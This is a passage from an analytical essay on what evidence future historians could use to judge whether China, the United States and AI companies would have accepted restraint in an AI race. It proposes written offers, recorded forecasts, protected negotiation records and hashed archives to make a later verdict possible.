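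This estimate is lower than the one for China, but it does not show that China is more willing to accept restraint. Chinese leaders seldom discuss their thinking in public, so outsiders have less evidence that they would refuse. The estimate also covers only one president. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders play a domestic political game on a four-year cycle, which can work against the country's long-term interest. Beijing might expect a promise by Trump to hold only until January 2029.

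### The evidence an AI race leaves

The Chinese Communist Party may never open its archives, and if it does, it could close them again, as the foreign ministry did after briefly opening its own. But a historian of the AI race will have sources that historians of Soviet missiles lacked, because much of the material is outside China.

American officials have records of chip export licences, Nvidia has records of orders, and companies that rent out computing power in other countries have records of their Chinese customers. These records could show how much computing China sought and when, even if China never opens its own files. They would miss smuggled chips and chips made in China. Satellites can photograph large data centres, as they photographed missile sites in 1961, but a data centre used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

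Published models may be the most unusual source. Anyone who keeps a copy of a downloadable Chinese model from 2026 can run it in 2046 and measure what it could do, which no historian can do with a Soviet missile. However, Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target, and a company or an army may have kept a stronger model to itself.

Researchers who move between countries are better placed to give candid evidence than most Cold War defectors were. Many leave for a salary or a university post, so they have less reason to discredit the government they left, and historians may be able to interview them without hiding them. However, most are engineers, who can say how much computing power their laboratory had but not what terms Xi would have accepted.

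Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether China was racing and does little to show whether China would have stopped. Kataev's papers on Soviet missiles had the same limitation.

Research on inspection would be better evidence that a government was willing to accept a limit. A government that expects to accept one has to decide how foreigners would count its chips, which buildings they could enter and how to protect secrets while they were there. If Chinese ministries paid engineers to study these questions in 2026, some of the results would probably appear in technical journals. An unwilling government might also fund such work, to learn how to fool inspectors. If a willing government would fund it 50 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 20 per cent, finding it would raise a 30 per cent prior that the government was willing to about 52 per cent.

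### Companies as rivals

The same question applies between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors each say or imply that stopping alone would only give the lead to somebody worse. That is a claim about what rivals would have done, and historians can test it in the same way.

OpenAI's 2018 charter made something close to an offer of restraint. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" neared building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger. This is more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have exchanged on slowing down. But a competitor could not rely on the promise, because OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified for the help.

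Lawsuits can reveal what executives believed in private. In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents during discovery, and some of them become public as exhibits. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email shows that one of OpenAI's founders already assumed somebody would refuse restraint, but it does not show that Google would have done so.

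Court records are distorted too, because lawyers choose the exhibits to win a case, much as Russian officials chose which files to release, and courts can keep the rest sealed. In a company where thousands of people write messages every day, a lawyer can find somebody who wanted a pause and somebody who laughed at the idea, whatever the leadership intended. A message is much stronger evidence if it comes from a person who could have ordered the pause, or if it shows staff working out what to do if a competitor agreed. A company that expected only refusals would have had little reason to do that planning.

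A company's silence about restraint is also hard to interpret. American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so a company that wanted a joint slowdown would have a legal reason not to propose one directly. Its lawyers would probably also tell staff not to write about it. Messages may also be missing because a company didn't keep them. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in a competition case over its app store.

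Chinese courts have no form of discovery as broad as the American one. Historians may therefore end up with thousands of candid American messages and hardly any Chinese ones, and the American companies will look more cynical partly because their messages are available to read.

### Making a later verdict possible

Governments and companies could improve this record with little effort, starting with written offers. A useful offer would cover the five points that the test-ban talks left unclear. For example, it might propose that both countries stop every training run above a stated amount of computing for 12 months from a fixed date. The limit would bind all companies on their territory, inspectors would count chips at the largest data centres, and the two presidents would decide.

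Offering two versions of an agreement would be better than offering one. The United States could keep its chip controls in the first and ease them step by step in the second. If Beijing refused the first and accepted the second, the dispute would have been about terms. If it refused both and proposed no changes, a refusal in principle would become much more likely. A government unwilling to accept restraint might still agree to the second version to get the chips, so the United States would have to ease the controls only after successful inspections. Making such an offer would be far less risky than holding back alone, which makes sense only above the cost threshold that also applied to earlier races.

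Officials should also write down what they expect before they get an answer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. Before then, American officials could each put a probability on China agreeing to a written definition of an AI incident, and Chinese officials could do the same for the United States. The usual score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If China agreed, an official who had said 20 per cent would score 0.64, and one who had said 60 per cent would score 0.16. One forecast proves little, but after 20 or 30 it would be clear whose view of the rival deserved attention. Officials should forecast agreement in principle, terms and compliance separately, because someone may judge one well and the others poorly.

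The records of the talks need protection too. The most valuable papers from Shenzhen are probably the interpreters' notes from both sides, which could settle whether Xi accepted the military rule that Bessent described. Both governments should keep the incident channel's complete log, including alerts that officials drafted but decided not to send.

The papers also need an opening date. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 lets Americans request a president's papers five years after he leaves office, though he can restrict some categories for up to 12 years and classified papers can stay closed for longer. Chinese law opens state archives after 25 years in principle, with wide exceptions. The two governments could agree to open their records of the AI dialogue in the same year, say 2051, and each could give a sealed copy to a neutral archive.

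Officials who know that strangers will read their notes may write less, or write for those strangers. Fallback terms are especially dangerous to put on paper. Codebreakers read Japan's in 1921, and a thief today could read a government's without breaking a code if he got into the right computer. Keeping few copies and setting a distant release date would reduce both problems but not remove them.

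A government that does not trust a neutral archive could publish a hash of each document, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. The hash does not reveal the document, but any change to the file produces a different hash, so anyone who gets the document in 2051 can check that it is the one from 2026. This would make it much harder to pass off a forged or rewritten instruction as real. A government could still hash two contradictory instructions now and release only the flattering one later, so each side would also have to publish a numbered list of its hashes and account for every item on the agreed date.
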